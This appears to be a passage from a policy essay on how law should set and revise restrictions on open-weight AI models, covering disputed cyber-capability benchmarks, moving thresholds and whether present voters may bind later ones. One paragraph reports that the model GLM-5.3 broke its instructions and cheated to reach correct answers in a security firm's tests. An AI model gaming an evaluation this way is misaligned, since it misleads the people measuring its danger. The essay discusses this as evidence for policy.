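The fresh vote would protect developers best if it came late. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. A vote that soon after an AI-assisted attack would slow officials down without protecting developers much. If officials could act first and Congress voted a year later, the vote wouldn't delay the emergency response, and legislators would know more about whether the restriction had been necessary.

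### Whose test counts?

Even a well-designed procedure can fail if people disagree about the measurements. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 matched leading American models at finding software flaws. It reportedly beat two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the CyberGym benchmark, but it did less well on other security tests. The comparison with Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's own researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

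Suppose a law let the agency lower the threshold once an open model came within six months of the closed frontier. The agency could act based on the CyberGym result but probably not based on Epoch's index, so whoever chose the test would in effect decide whether the threshold could be lowered. Some of the testers also have a stake in the result. Zhipu benefits from a high score, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's.

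Testers also have to decide which answers to count. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had some success with multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A tester who throws out answers a model reached by cheating will give it a lower score. But a criminal who wants to get into a bank's network won't care how the model does it, so the lower score isn't necessarily the better measure of danger.

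Even a single institute can get different results for the same model. When AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, the model was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network. AISI couldn't tell whether the model had stalled in the longer attacks because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

Congress could avoid arguments about which test to use by naming one in the law, but tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. By 1 December, two closed OpenAI models with their safeguards off had solved the hardest of these in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If the law had named the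 April test, officials could not have used it to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one eight months later.

A threshold based on comparison with existing models has a similar weakness. In 2025 OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this approach a "moving target". If each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, developers can eventually release a very dangerous one without any release failing the test.

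The law could have an outside panel update the tests on a fixed schedule and require two laboratories with no stake in the result to agree. Developers would then at least know who chose the tests and that nobody chose them after seeing the results.

### What right do today's advocates have?

Any of these arrangements would let people alive now limit what later voters can easily do. Safety advocates and AI developers in 2026 have no special right to decide which models the voters of 2040 may restrict. Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation's majority lasts. Madison replied that the uncertainty would discourage steady work, and open-weight developers make a similar argument against a movable threshold.

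The political theorist Jon Elster offers another reply in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster had once thought that societies used constitutions to bind themselves in the same way, but in this book he accepted that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, including rivals and later generations who never agreed to it. Limits on power therefore often do what the democratic objection condemns, and few people would abolish a bill of rights for that reason.

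But this doesn't justify every limit. Free speech and regular elections help later voters govern themselves and remove officials they dislike. A ban on lowering a threshold below 10^26 FLOP would do much less for self-government, though it might help a little if open models kept power from concentrating in a few companies. It would also rest on a guess about a technology that changes every few months, and the voters of 2040 will know far more about the dangers than anyone who wrote the law.

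Binding the procedure is easier to defend than binding the threshold. Elster discusses delays and special majorities as protection against decisions made in passion. A delay leaves the choice with later voters, but they have to want the change for more than a few weeks. If they dislike the procedure, they can elect a Congress that repeals it.

The democratic objection also applies to open-weight developers. A company that publishes a dangerous model makes a decision for the voters of 2040, and no Congress they elect can reverse it.
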